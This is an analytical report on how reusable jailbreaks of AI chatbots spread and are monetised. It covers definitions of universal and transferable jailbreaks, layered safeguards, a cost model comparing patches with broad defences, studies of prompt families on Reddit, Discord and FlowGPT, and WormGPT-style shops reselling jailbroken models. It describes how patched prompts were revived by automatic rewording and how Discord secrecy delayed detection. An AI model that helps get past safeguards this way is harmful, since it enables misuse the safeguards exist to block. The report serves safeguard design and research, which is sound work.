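# How reusable jailbreaks spread and what that means for safeguard design

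## Reusable jailbreaks and the two ways to defend against them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer has set up to stop misuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, malware and similar harms, and some users look for ways around that training. Many jailbreaks work for only one question. A reusable jailbreak also works on other requests, on another company's model or on a later version of the same model, so once one person finds it, thousands of people who could never have found it themselves can use it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that many more people start probing a model once it is public, and that some who would never misuse it may share what they find with others who would.

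Developers can block each reusable jailbreak once they learn of it, or they can try to design safeguards so that no single jailbreak is very useful to many people. Most will want to do some of both, but staff time and users' patience are limited, so they need to decide which to prioritize. That decision depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find, how much it unlocks, how many people use it, and how long it keeps working.

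The attacker throughout is the user, who types the prompt and wants the harmful answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the word "direct" only for attacks of this kind. Attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read are a different problem.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The developer also adds classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems. One kind checks the request before the model receives it. Another checks the answer before the user sees it, often together with the request, because an answer that looks innocent can be harmful in context. Either kind can block the exchange immediately.

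Afterwards, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs more powerful classifiers offline to detect successful and attempted jailbreaks. Detections can then lead to account penalties. In a hypothetical system described by Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks at sign-up make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Anthropic also vets certain organisations by hand and lets them use models without the classifiers' restrictions.

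The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sorts these defences by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* of February 2025. System safeguards stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop that person from gaining access. Maintenance safeguards, which include patches and bounties for reported jailbreaks, keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

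No safeguard layer is reliable alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the usual term for stacking them, defence in depth, and concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A user who gets a harmful answer has beaten only the layers that act in real time. Offline monitoring may still catch the exchange, and then the user loses their account and the developer learns the technique. Each additional person who uses a jailbreak gives monitoring more chances to detect it, so popular jailbreaks should stop working sooner, at least where usage is monitored.

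The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that users of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, can switch off the added monitors and cheaply remove the trained refusals. The maker cannot patch copies it no longer hosts.

### Reuse across requests, models and versions

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. A jailbreak transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was found on, including later versions of that model. The phrase "universal and transferable" goes back to a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) still referred to it in June 2026, when he wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack.

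Universality and transfer are independent. A universal jailbreak may stop working when the model it was made for is updated, and a jailbreak that unlocks a single behaviour may work on five companies' products. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker doesn't have to search for a new one for each question. A jailbreak that transfers has a larger market, because customers of several companies can use it, and it lasts longer, because a fix at one company doesn't stop it working on the others' products.

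Jailbreaks can transfer between models that differ greatly in size and cost. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 episode from the security news site CyberScoop, discusses jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and later worked on frontier systems, the most capable ones on the market. This is a problem for any defence that relies on watching the attacker search. The target company can't see a search run on a downloaded model, so its first chance to see the technique comes when it is already finished.

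The best public figures on what an old technique can do to a new target come from the UK AI Security Institute. Its red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, tested two leading systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes to break the earlier one because a publicly known attack worked. The later one required a new universal jailbreak, which took over seven hours of expert effort to develop. The roughly fortyfold gap shows progress in safeguards, as the Institute says, but it also gives a rough idea of how much labour reuse can save. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems differed and nobody measured how long it would have taken to develop a new attack on the earlier one.

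### How testers define "universal"

Universality is a matter of degree, and testers draw the line in different places. Anthropic has a standing bounty that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* page describes a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably draws out forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt", and a narrow one as a technique that depends on the particulars of one question or context. Taken literally, the universal definition is much more demanding than the test Anthropic uses. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biology questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. So "universal" in this programme means broad within biology. The scope sounded wider in August 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* spoke of exploits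 that bypass safety guardrails "across a wide range of areas". In a later contest, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail.

The UK AI Security Institute defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests on a given model. The definition sets no minimum success rate, but the Institute adds a standard of quality. It has found at least one universal jailbreak for every system tested, and these extract forbidden information about as accurately as a comparable model with no safeguards would supply it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies, who works on the Institute's attacks, says a universal jailbreak lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model, so getting a chatbot to say one toxic thing does not count.

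The two organisations would agree about most real cases but could disagree about a jailbreak that answers eight questions out of ten. It fails the all-ten rule, but the Institute would count it as universal if an attacker could complete a harmful process with those eight answers, which is sometimes possible. For FAR.AI, a research non-profit, a jailbreak can count as universal even if it works in only one of the five misuse domains covered by its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the universal jailbreaks it found by random search tended to work in only one. Clymer and colleagues use the strictest definition. Their universal jailbreak is a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that yields the same answer as unrestricted access. Few real techniques can meet this definition, but it suits a worst-case calculation. Any count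 of universal jailbreaks should therefore be reported with its threshold, and a developer can truthfully report "no universal jailbreak found" even when there are a good number of serious partial ones.

Universality also differs from the break rates that testers publish for single attempts. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt on chemical weapons requests, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance. If a project needed 20 separate answers and every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, the user would need about 1,400 attempts on average, which would leave monitors a long record to examine. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who gets through once will try the same thing again. A universal jailbreak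 is the extreme case, in which the method that produced the first answer also produces the other 19 with little extra effort.

Anthropic distinguishes two grades of jailbreak below universal. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets through only to requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one specific behaviour that the company actually meant to block. Anthropic rates most narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, reasoning that their narrowness limits the attacker. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), however, argues that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about how many different kinds of help a harmful project needs.

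### Patches and broad defences

A patch is a change that a developer makes to stop one known jailbreak or its close variants. In June 2026, for instance, after a report of one technique against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Quick patches usually cause such false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that patches faster. It gathers jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and a bounty, adds them to the training data, and updates both the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when an amateur could afford them.

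A broad defence aims to keep any single technique from working across many harmful requests. In June 2026, Anthropic said that perfect resistance does not appear possible today, so it had tried, among other things, to keep jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow. Breadth matters because universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards", as Anthropic researchers quoted by VentureBeat in 2025 put it. The researchers added that such jailbreaks could let non-experts carry out complex scientific work they otherwise couldn't.

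Developers can use the same tools for either strategy. For example, a classifier is a patch if it is trained on one reported prompt, but a broad defence if it is trained on everything that counts as dangerous biology. The strategies differ in which part of the attacker's work they affect.

### A cost model

Suppose that a group of people share what they find, and split the bill:

cost per user = (finds needed × cost per find) ÷ users served before the patch

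"Finds needed" is the number of separate jailbreaks the project requires. "Cost per find", or search cost, is everything the attacker spends to get one working jailbreak, including on failed attempts. The number of users served depends on how fast the technique spreads and on its lifetime, which runs from first use until it stops working. Patches reduce the number of users by shortening that lifetime. Broad defences raise the number of finds needed and may also raise the cost of each.

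The following figures are invented. A harmful project needs 20 different kinds of help from a model, and a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find. One universal jailbreak covers all 20, so 500 users who share it pay $20 each. If a fast patch cuts the number of users to 50, each pays $200. If a broad defence leaves only narrow jailbreaks, each covering one kind of help and still costing $10,000, the project needs 20 of them, for a total of $200,000. That is $400 each for 500 users, or $4,000 each for 50.

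| What attackers can find | Total cost | Per user, 500 users | Per user, 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal jailbreak at $10,000 | $10,000 | $20 | $200 |
| Twenty narrow jailbreaks at $10,000 each | $200,000 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Twenty narrow jailbreaks at $500 each | $10,000 | $20 | $200 |

On these numbers, the patch multiplies the cost of misuse by ten, the broad defence multiplies it by twenty, and the two together multiply it by two hundred. The total cost also matters for an attacker working alone. Clymer and colleagues define their novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. That person could pay for the universal jailbreak but could not come close to paying for twenty narrow ones.

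In the bottom row of the table, a narrow jailbreak costs only $500, so twenty of them cost as much as one universal jailbreak, and breaking universality gains the defender nothing. The break-even price is the cost of a universal jailbreak divided by the number of kinds of help needed. There is some reason to worry that real narrow jailbreaks cost less than this. Anthropic expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, at a time when nobody had found a universal one, and it says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a project needs 20 kinds of help. If it needs only one, a narrow jailbreak is as useful as a universal one, whatever either costs.

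Breaking universality can still help when narrow jailbreaks are cheap, because it splits up the customers who share the cost. The example assumes that all 500 users want the same 20 things. If they instead formed ten groups of 50 whose projects had no steps in common, a universal jailbreak would still cost each user $20, but each group would need its own set of 20 narrow jailbreaks. Even at $500 apiece, a set would cost $10,000, or $200 per group member.

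The formula leaves out price, the work of checking answers, and some risks to each user. A low cost per user does not mean a low price. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which is about the economics of finding software bugs, separates production cost from market price because production cost limits supply but does not determine the price. A seller with no competitors may charge far more than $20, while a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak for fun charges nothing. The paper also counts the cost of checking each bug found. Jailbreakers have to check their results too, and a novice who gets a fluent answer about chemistry may be unable to tell whether it is right. Sharing a jailbreak also does not reduce some risks to each user, such as an account ban.

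Time is missing as well, and Clymer and colleagues supply it, because their attacker pays in hours. They start with the chance that a novice succeeds after a given time with an unrestricted model, and then shift that curve by the time lost to safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests made so far, Q is the number of requests the novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting around the safeguards for those r requests. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success without and with safeguards, respectively. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 60 requests and the novice makes three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If the novice spends five days finding a universal jailbreak and no further time on the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success on day 25. If every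 request needs a fresh day of searching, they reach it on day 80. In this model, a universal jailbreak makes E(r) jump once and then stay flat.

The time model can also help judge whether a patch is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and every attempt under way continues as if the safeguards were gone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who responded within one month stayed inside it. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they assume that news of the jailbreak prompts nobody new to try. That assumption is optimistic where jailbreaks circulate among thousands of people. Even so, the right comparison is between how quickly the patch arrives and how long the project takes. They accept that a month is too slow if a few days of help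 are enough to cause the harm. A patch also cannot remove answers that users have already saved.

Companies have begun to grade jailbreaks on some of these quantities. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 has separate scores for discoverability and for breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks on which a technique works. A technique that is already public gets full marks for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. In the cost model, breadth lowers the number of finds needed, while discoverability affects how many users a find reaches. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating, which covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These scales rank jailbreaks against one another, but developers need real numbers for the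 formula to decide how to divide their effort between patches and broad defences.

The spread of prompts from chat groups to public websites affects how many people use a jailbreak and how long it lasts, which also depends on how quickly companies patch it. Criminal shops provide market prices, and the trade in stolen accounts shows how much access adds to each user's costs. A study of forum posts tests whether the 500 customers exist. Tests of classifiers and FAR.AI's trial of four models provide the cost of finding universal jailbreaks. The recall of Claude Fable 5 shows the cost of reacting to a narrow one. The difficulty of reporting a jailbreak to several companies at once determines how long a transferable technique keeps working elsewhere after the first company fixes it. The catch depends on the cost of finding a narrow jailbreak, which is the hardest of these figures to obtain.

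## How jailbreak prompts spread from chat groups to public websites

Most of the public evidence on how jailbreaks spread dates from 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) collected prompts that people posted online between December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, and December 2023. The models it tested are obsolete, so its success rates no longer apply, but the route that prompts took from one platform to another may have changed less.

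The researchers collected prompts from 14 sources. Three were forums on Reddit, a discussion site that anyone can read, and six were servers on Discord, a chat app whose groups people join through an invitation link. The other five were three websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. The sources held 15,140 prompts, and the researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. Three people then independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

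Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those posted exactly one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the posters were amateurs, and commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. They made up 3.5% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks and shared, very roughly, 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account shared 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

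Readers far outnumbered posters. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023, and the jailbreaks collected there came from 183 accounts.

### Families of prompts and how long they worked

Many of the 1,405 prompts were edited copies of one another. To group them, the researchers counted how many single-character changes would turn one prompt into another for each pair. They linked pairs whose similarity exceeded a threshold, then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside and few outside. This produced 131 families of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". Eleven families had nine or more prompts.

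The researchers tested five prompts from each of those 11 families, and 129 drawn at random from the others. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited the model from answering, 30 for each of 13 topics, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. They asked each question five times with each prompt. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question rather than refusing or giving a vague description. Some of the topics were mild, such as legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions without any jailbreak. The questions about illegal activity are more informative because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52% with an average jailbreak from the large families and 100% with the best.

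| | 11 largest families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Sources reached, on average | 7 | 2 |
| Accounts sharing the family, on average | 24 | 2 |
| Days in circulation, on average | 208 | 42 |
| Average success, GPT-3.5 of March 2023 | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Tested prompts with over 95% success, same version | 15 of 55 | 16 of 129 |
| Average success, GPT-3.5 of November 2023 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Best prompt, same version | 47.7% | 86.7% |

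Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families spread because they worked. The figures support this only weakly. The average prompt from a small family worked nearly as well, and a family with more posts will almost automatically cover more days and more accounts. Very effective prompts were about twice as common in the large families, but many other very effective prompts appeared on Discord or a website and never spread widely.

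Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other models, with success rates reaching 91% on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% or more on two smaller open-weight models, ChatGLM and Vicuna.

A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so the researchers also tested the jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The large jailbreak families succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the 6 November version. A good prompt from early 2023 therefore probably worked for at least four months and perhaps for nine or ten. The researchers could not detect changes OpenAI made between those dates or outside the model itself.

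The November drop looks like the result of a patch. When the researchers attached one of the disabled prompts to a harmless arithmetic problem, the model refused that too, which suggests that it was reacting to the prompt rather than to the danger of the question. Automatic rewording raised the success rate of the best large-family prompt from 48% back to as much as 86%, usually in fewer than ten tries. In the cost model's terms, the patch ended the original prompt's lifetime but barely made a replacement harder to find.

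The patch also worked better against the popular families. Three prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of them came from Discord. Three prompts are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if developers fix the prompts that many people use and overlook the rest.

### From Discord and Reddit to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large family, which includes the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a developer that monitored only websites would typically have found them about three weeks after users began sharing them.

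Jailbreak families that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its recorded posts run from 3 April to 9 September 2023, so it seems to have been on Discord alone for more than two thirds of that period and to have reached Reddit only about two weeks before its last recorded post.

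Shen and colleagues read the comments under the Discord posts and found people asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They cautiously infer that the delay may have been deliberate. The comments are good evidence of motive, but they concern only one family of prompts, and others may have spread slowly just because outsiders cannot easily search Discord. The sample also understates secrecy, because the researchers chose their six servers from the largest in a public directory, and a group that successfully kept its prompts secret would probably not be in the data.

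The pattern changed in the second half of 2023. From September, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts each month, and some new families appeared on websites without first passing through Reddit or Discord, so the 23-day lag mostly describes the earlier period. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to collection sites such as FlowGPT, where users began to package a jailbreak with a model and release the two as a service, while Reddit and Discord became places to advertise it. People who use such a service no longer have to find a prompt, copy it and check that it still works. Criminal shops sell much the same combination of jailbreak and model.

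A good deal of the growth on websites seems to have been erotica, which matters much less for this subject than a prompt that also unlocks malware. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' public data and removed 1,036 of 2,674 because they were single-purpose stories meant to draw out explicit content. All 1,036 came from FlowGPT. Only about a third of the 2,674 were universal, meaning they worked with any harmful question the user added. The files they used held more entries than the 1,405 in Shen and colleagues' original paper, so these shares do not apply exactly to that paper's set.

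### What votes on JailbreakChat can show

JailbreakChat, one of the three websites, came closest to a public ranking of universal jailbreaks. Anyone could upload a prompt, and the site listed it after brief vetting. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it didn't, and could change their vote later. The site placed the prompts with the most upvotes minus downvotes at the top.

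The site is no longer maintained, but Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of its data from between 26 February and 27 December 2023. After discarding unsuitable prompts, they had vote histories for 76 jailbreaks. They used the votes to estimate how often each jailbreak was used, so that they could test jailbreak detectors on a realistic daily stream of attacks. They assumed two kinds of user, each equally likely to be the source of a simulated attack. A novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, v, while an experienced user follows trends and picks in proportion to the rate at which votes are rising, dv/dt.

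As an invented example, suppose the site lists two prompts. The older one has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the older prompt 90% of the time, and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time. A simulation with equal numbers of novices and experienced users therefore gives each prompt half of the use. If the true mix were nine novices to one experienced user, the older prompt would get 82%. The votes cannot show which mix is right, because they record approval rather than use.

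There are other reasons not to treat the votes as a count of users. Anyone who copied a prompt without logging in left no record. The ranking showed newcomers the popular prompts first, so early votes attracted more votes. An upvote also stays in place after a jailbreak is patched unless the voter returns to change it. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so the later votes mostly rank older prompts. The vote histories do show that attention moved from one jailbreak to another over months, but not how many people used each one or what they asked for.

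### PrompTrend and the forums of 2025

A newer study, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), covers January to May 2025. Its system monitors Reddit, Discord, X, the code-sharing site GitHub and some security forums. A keyword filter picks out posts about getting round safeguards, and a language model then judges whether each is relevant. The system found 352 candidates, and 198 remained after the researchers removed unreadable files and near-duplicates. Of these, 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and 7.6% from the security forums.

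Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord share as the share of jailbreaks first seen there. It is weak evidence of where jailbreaks begin, because the study took a snapshot and did not follow prompts between platforms. Its diagram of a jailbreak travelling from a forum to GitHub, Discord and finally Reddit is hypothetical. The Reddit collector covered three general forums but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which probably lowered Reddit's share. The system also did not cover prompt-collection sites like FlowGPT, so its data cannot show whether the move to websites in late 2023 continued.

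The team tested the prompts on four OpenAI and five Anthropic models, altering each prompt in 71 ways. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%. The models refused outright in 52.9% of attempts and gave partial or ambiguous answers in 44.9%.

Safeguards almost certainly improved after March 2023, but the drop from 68.5% to 2.0% does not show that public jailbreaks had nearly stopped working, because the two figures measure different things. Shen and colleagues used prompts as people had posted them and included many mild questions. Gasmi and colleagues averaged over 71 alterations, some of which may have broken a prompt that worked in its original form. A real user needs only one version that works, whatever the average. At 2.0%, an average prompt would succeed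 in between one and two of its 71 versions on a given model, though a few prompts may account for most of the successes.

The tests also seem to have included duplicate prompts, which would give extra weight to prompts that people had reposted. The paper reports 199,368 test runs and attributes the excess over the planned number to repeated attempts after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of readable files before the team removed duplicates. A separate analysis in the same paper reports success rates of 11% to 17%, which are hard to reconcile with 2.0%. That analysis used 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the total, so it may count a prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models.

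Gasmi and colleagues write at one point that only 16.9% of successful prompts transfer between model families, but their results section applies that percentage to ways of altering a prompt. About a dozen of these (12 out of 71 is 16.9%) had more than 2% success with both companies' models. The percentage doesn't measure how many of the jailbreaks themselves transferred.

### From posts to harm

A jailbreak posted on a forum does harm only if someone copies it, the model complies, the answer is useful and the person acts on it. Post counts don't directly measure any of these steps, but chat logs help measure the first two.

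For *(INTHE)WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April and November 2023 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. They collected about 652,000 conversations from roughly 191,000 internet addresses, and found that many of the jailbreaks in them were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times. "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, but succeeded only 16% of the time, while five of the other six succeeded more than 60% of the time. A famous jailbreak can evidently keep attracting users after it has mostly stopped working, which is another reason to be careful with votes.

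Alphabreak, one of the seven, had 72 users. Its name is also among the most distinctive terms in the "Anarchy" family of prompts, which Discord users had tried to keep to themselves. If Alphabreak is one of those prompts or a close variant, their secrecy delayed wider use but did not prevent it.

OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the offensive user messages in the logs as sexual, and at least three of the seven jailbreaks have names that refer to erotica, so most of this use was not dangerous in the sense that worries governments. "Success" here meant only that an automatic filter flagged the model's reply. That measure counts a rude story as a success but might miss a calm, accurate answer about making a weapon.

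Zhao and colleagues also claim in their abstract that jailbreaks posted online produced a majority of the potentially unsafe use. Their figures make that doubtful. At least one of two filters flagged about 178,000 user messages as offensive, and the leading jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times, which is around 6% of that number. Follow-up messages and less common jailbreaks would raise the share, but they would have to raise it to more than half. The abstract of the enlarged version, *WildChat* (2024), omits the claim. The service probably also attracted more jailbreaking than ordinary ChatGPT because users needed no account. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in such logs, makes this point about anonymous public chat services in general.

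*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) concludes, more optimistically, that there is a limit to how sophisticated users' jailbreaks get and that defenders can catch up. The researchers analysed a sample from 2.2 million conversations, including the WildChat logs, and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than normal chat on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. Users' behaviour stayed stable over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to a model update.

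That conclusion is too strong for reusable jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues count any toxic exchange as a jailbreak, so their sample includes people who were merely rude to a chatbot and weren't trying to get past a safeguard. Shen and colleagues, who looked at prompts shared as jailbreaks, found them 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts. They also found that the June version of GPT-3.5 resisted known jailbreaks hardly better than the March version, so the June improvement may have come mainly from plain offensive requests. More importantly, users can copy jailbreaks that they lack the skill to write. Creo and colleagues themselves warn that laypeople could replicate methods developed by researchers.

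Public posts can therefore overstate harm, because many posters are hobbyists, many prompts are for erotica and many do not work. They can also understate it, because the people who would lose most from a patch have a reason to stay off public forums. No prompt in the PrompTrend collection scored above 47 on the team's 100-point risk scale, and Gasmi and colleagues suspect that the serious techniques stay in criminal forums or state programmes. This is plausible, but a study of public forums cannot test it.

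Public forums may also be becoming a worse guide to new jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025, when the forum had over 229,000 users, about 17 times its membership in 2023. The site X was changing its rules against jailbreaking at the same time. Closing the forum should make jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, but it also removes a place where developers could read new ones for free. The minority who persist can move to private Discord servers, where in 2023 a family of jailbreaks could circulate for more than three months before it reached a public site.

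## WormGPT and the shops that resell jailbroken commercial models

People who can't find a working jailbreak, or don't want to look for one, can pay for a chatbot that comes with one. Sellers on criminal forums and the messaging app Telegram advertise chatbots that will supposedly answer anything, usually for a monthly fee. Most of these products are wrappers. The seller adds a jailbreak to each customer's request, sends both to another company's model, and returns the answer under the seller's brand.

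WormGPT, the brand that made this market famous, originally ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, rather than on a jailbroken commercial model, so no AI company could patch it or close its account. A 23-year-old Portuguese programmer released it in June 2023 on HackForums, an English-language forum with a busy trade in cybercrime tools. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, that roughly 200 customers had paid. By then he had begun to block requests about ransomware, murder and drug trafficking, and he wanted people to think of WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. He also said that it was no different from "chatgpt with jailbreaks", except that it had a big dataset. If so, his customers could have got most of what they paid for by copying a prompt from Reddit.

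The interview appeared on 8 August 2023 and gave his real name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) says that WormGPT closed the same day and that its makers blamed the press attention.

Other sellers then took the name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats "WormGPT" as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and reports that the modern versions share no code with the original. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro found several Telegram channels and several FlowGPT chatbots using the name. One website with almost the same name was looking for investors and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 of them, a figure the researchers doubt. A price or customer count for "WormGPT" is therefore of little use without a date and a seller.

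### What a seller needs

A seller needs a jailbreak, access to someone else's model and a chat interface to run a wrapper. When the AI company patches the jailbreak, the seller can replace it or switch to another company's model. Customers see only the interface, so they may never notice the change.

This changes the cost model. When people share a jailbreak on a forum, a patch cuts them all off, and each has to find another. In a shop the customers stay, and the seller has to find or buy the replacement:

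monthly cost per customer = (patches per month × cost per find) ÷ customers + model fees per customer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has 200 customers who each pay $60 a month, and that the seller must spend $1,000 to replace the jailbreak after each patch. One patch a month would cost the seller $5 per customer and four would cost $20, which the subscriptions would cover. A shop with only 20 customers would spend $200 per customer on four patches and lose money. Frequent patches should therefore drive out small shops before large ones. When a shop survives, a patch interrupts misuse only until the seller finds a replacement.

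A broad defence would hurt the large shop more. A seller who promises to answer everything needs a universal jailbreak or something close to it. With only narrow jailbreaks, the seller would have to keep a collection, match one to each request, and replace each one as companies patch it. If the shop needed 20 narrow jailbreaks at $1,000 each and had to replace them all every month, it would spend $100 per customer, well above the $60 fee. The result again depends on narrow jailbreaks not being much cheaper than universal ones.

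The shop also takes on the risk of being banned, which people who use a jailbreak themselves have to bear. The AI company sees the seller's account, so it would ban the seller, and a customer loses at most a subscription. But requests from hundreds of people may pass through a few accounts, which should make the shop easier to notice than if each customer used their own account. Closing the shop's accounts also cuts off all its customers at once.

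Most of this is inferred from how the business works. Researchers have rarely, if ever, watched a seller respond to a patch, so any estimate of how long it takes to replace a jailbreak is a guess.

### What researchers got for their money

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of the early market. It examined 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised AI services for crime. Those 25 listings covered 14 services, and one vendor had posted 11 of the listings. The study also found 198 chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

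Lin and colleagues paid for at least ten of the services. Seven sellers delivered, while three, including those behind WormGPT and another well-known brand, FraudGPT, took the money and sent nothing. Two free copies brought the number of services they could test to nine. Six of the nine ran on OpenAI's models. Three of those six used older models that they class as uncensored, so the sellers probably needed no jailbreak.

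The researchers found prices from $5 to $199 a month. They compare these with the $399 price of a worm, a piece of malware that spreads by itself, on sale in underground forums. The comparison rests on a single worm, and the products are different, so it is weak evidence that AI is cheaper. The worm is finished software, while a subscriber still has to get working code out of the chatbot and pays again every month. Two months of BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive service and one of the three that never arrived, would have cost $398.

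Price was a poor guide to quality. Evil-GPT cost $10, and 57% of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that would compile. For BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, the figure was 22%. When the researchers asked all nine services for attacks on two documented flaws in a real program, they got 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In another test, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, but only 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. These results are out of date, because a wrapper is roughly as capable as the model behind it and current models write much better code.

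In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings in the study were still online, but only four of the nine services were still available. Counting listings would have made the market look far healthier than it was. Three services had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they used, and two because their websites had closed. Lin and colleagues do not attribute any closure to a patch.

All three services that the researchers describe as built on jailbreak prompts were still available. This is a little surprising, since Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most public jailbreaks. Perhaps the sellers had replaced their prompts, as their business model would lead us to expect. But the researchers counted a service as available if it was "operational or accessible", so some sellers may have kept selling prompts that no longer worked.

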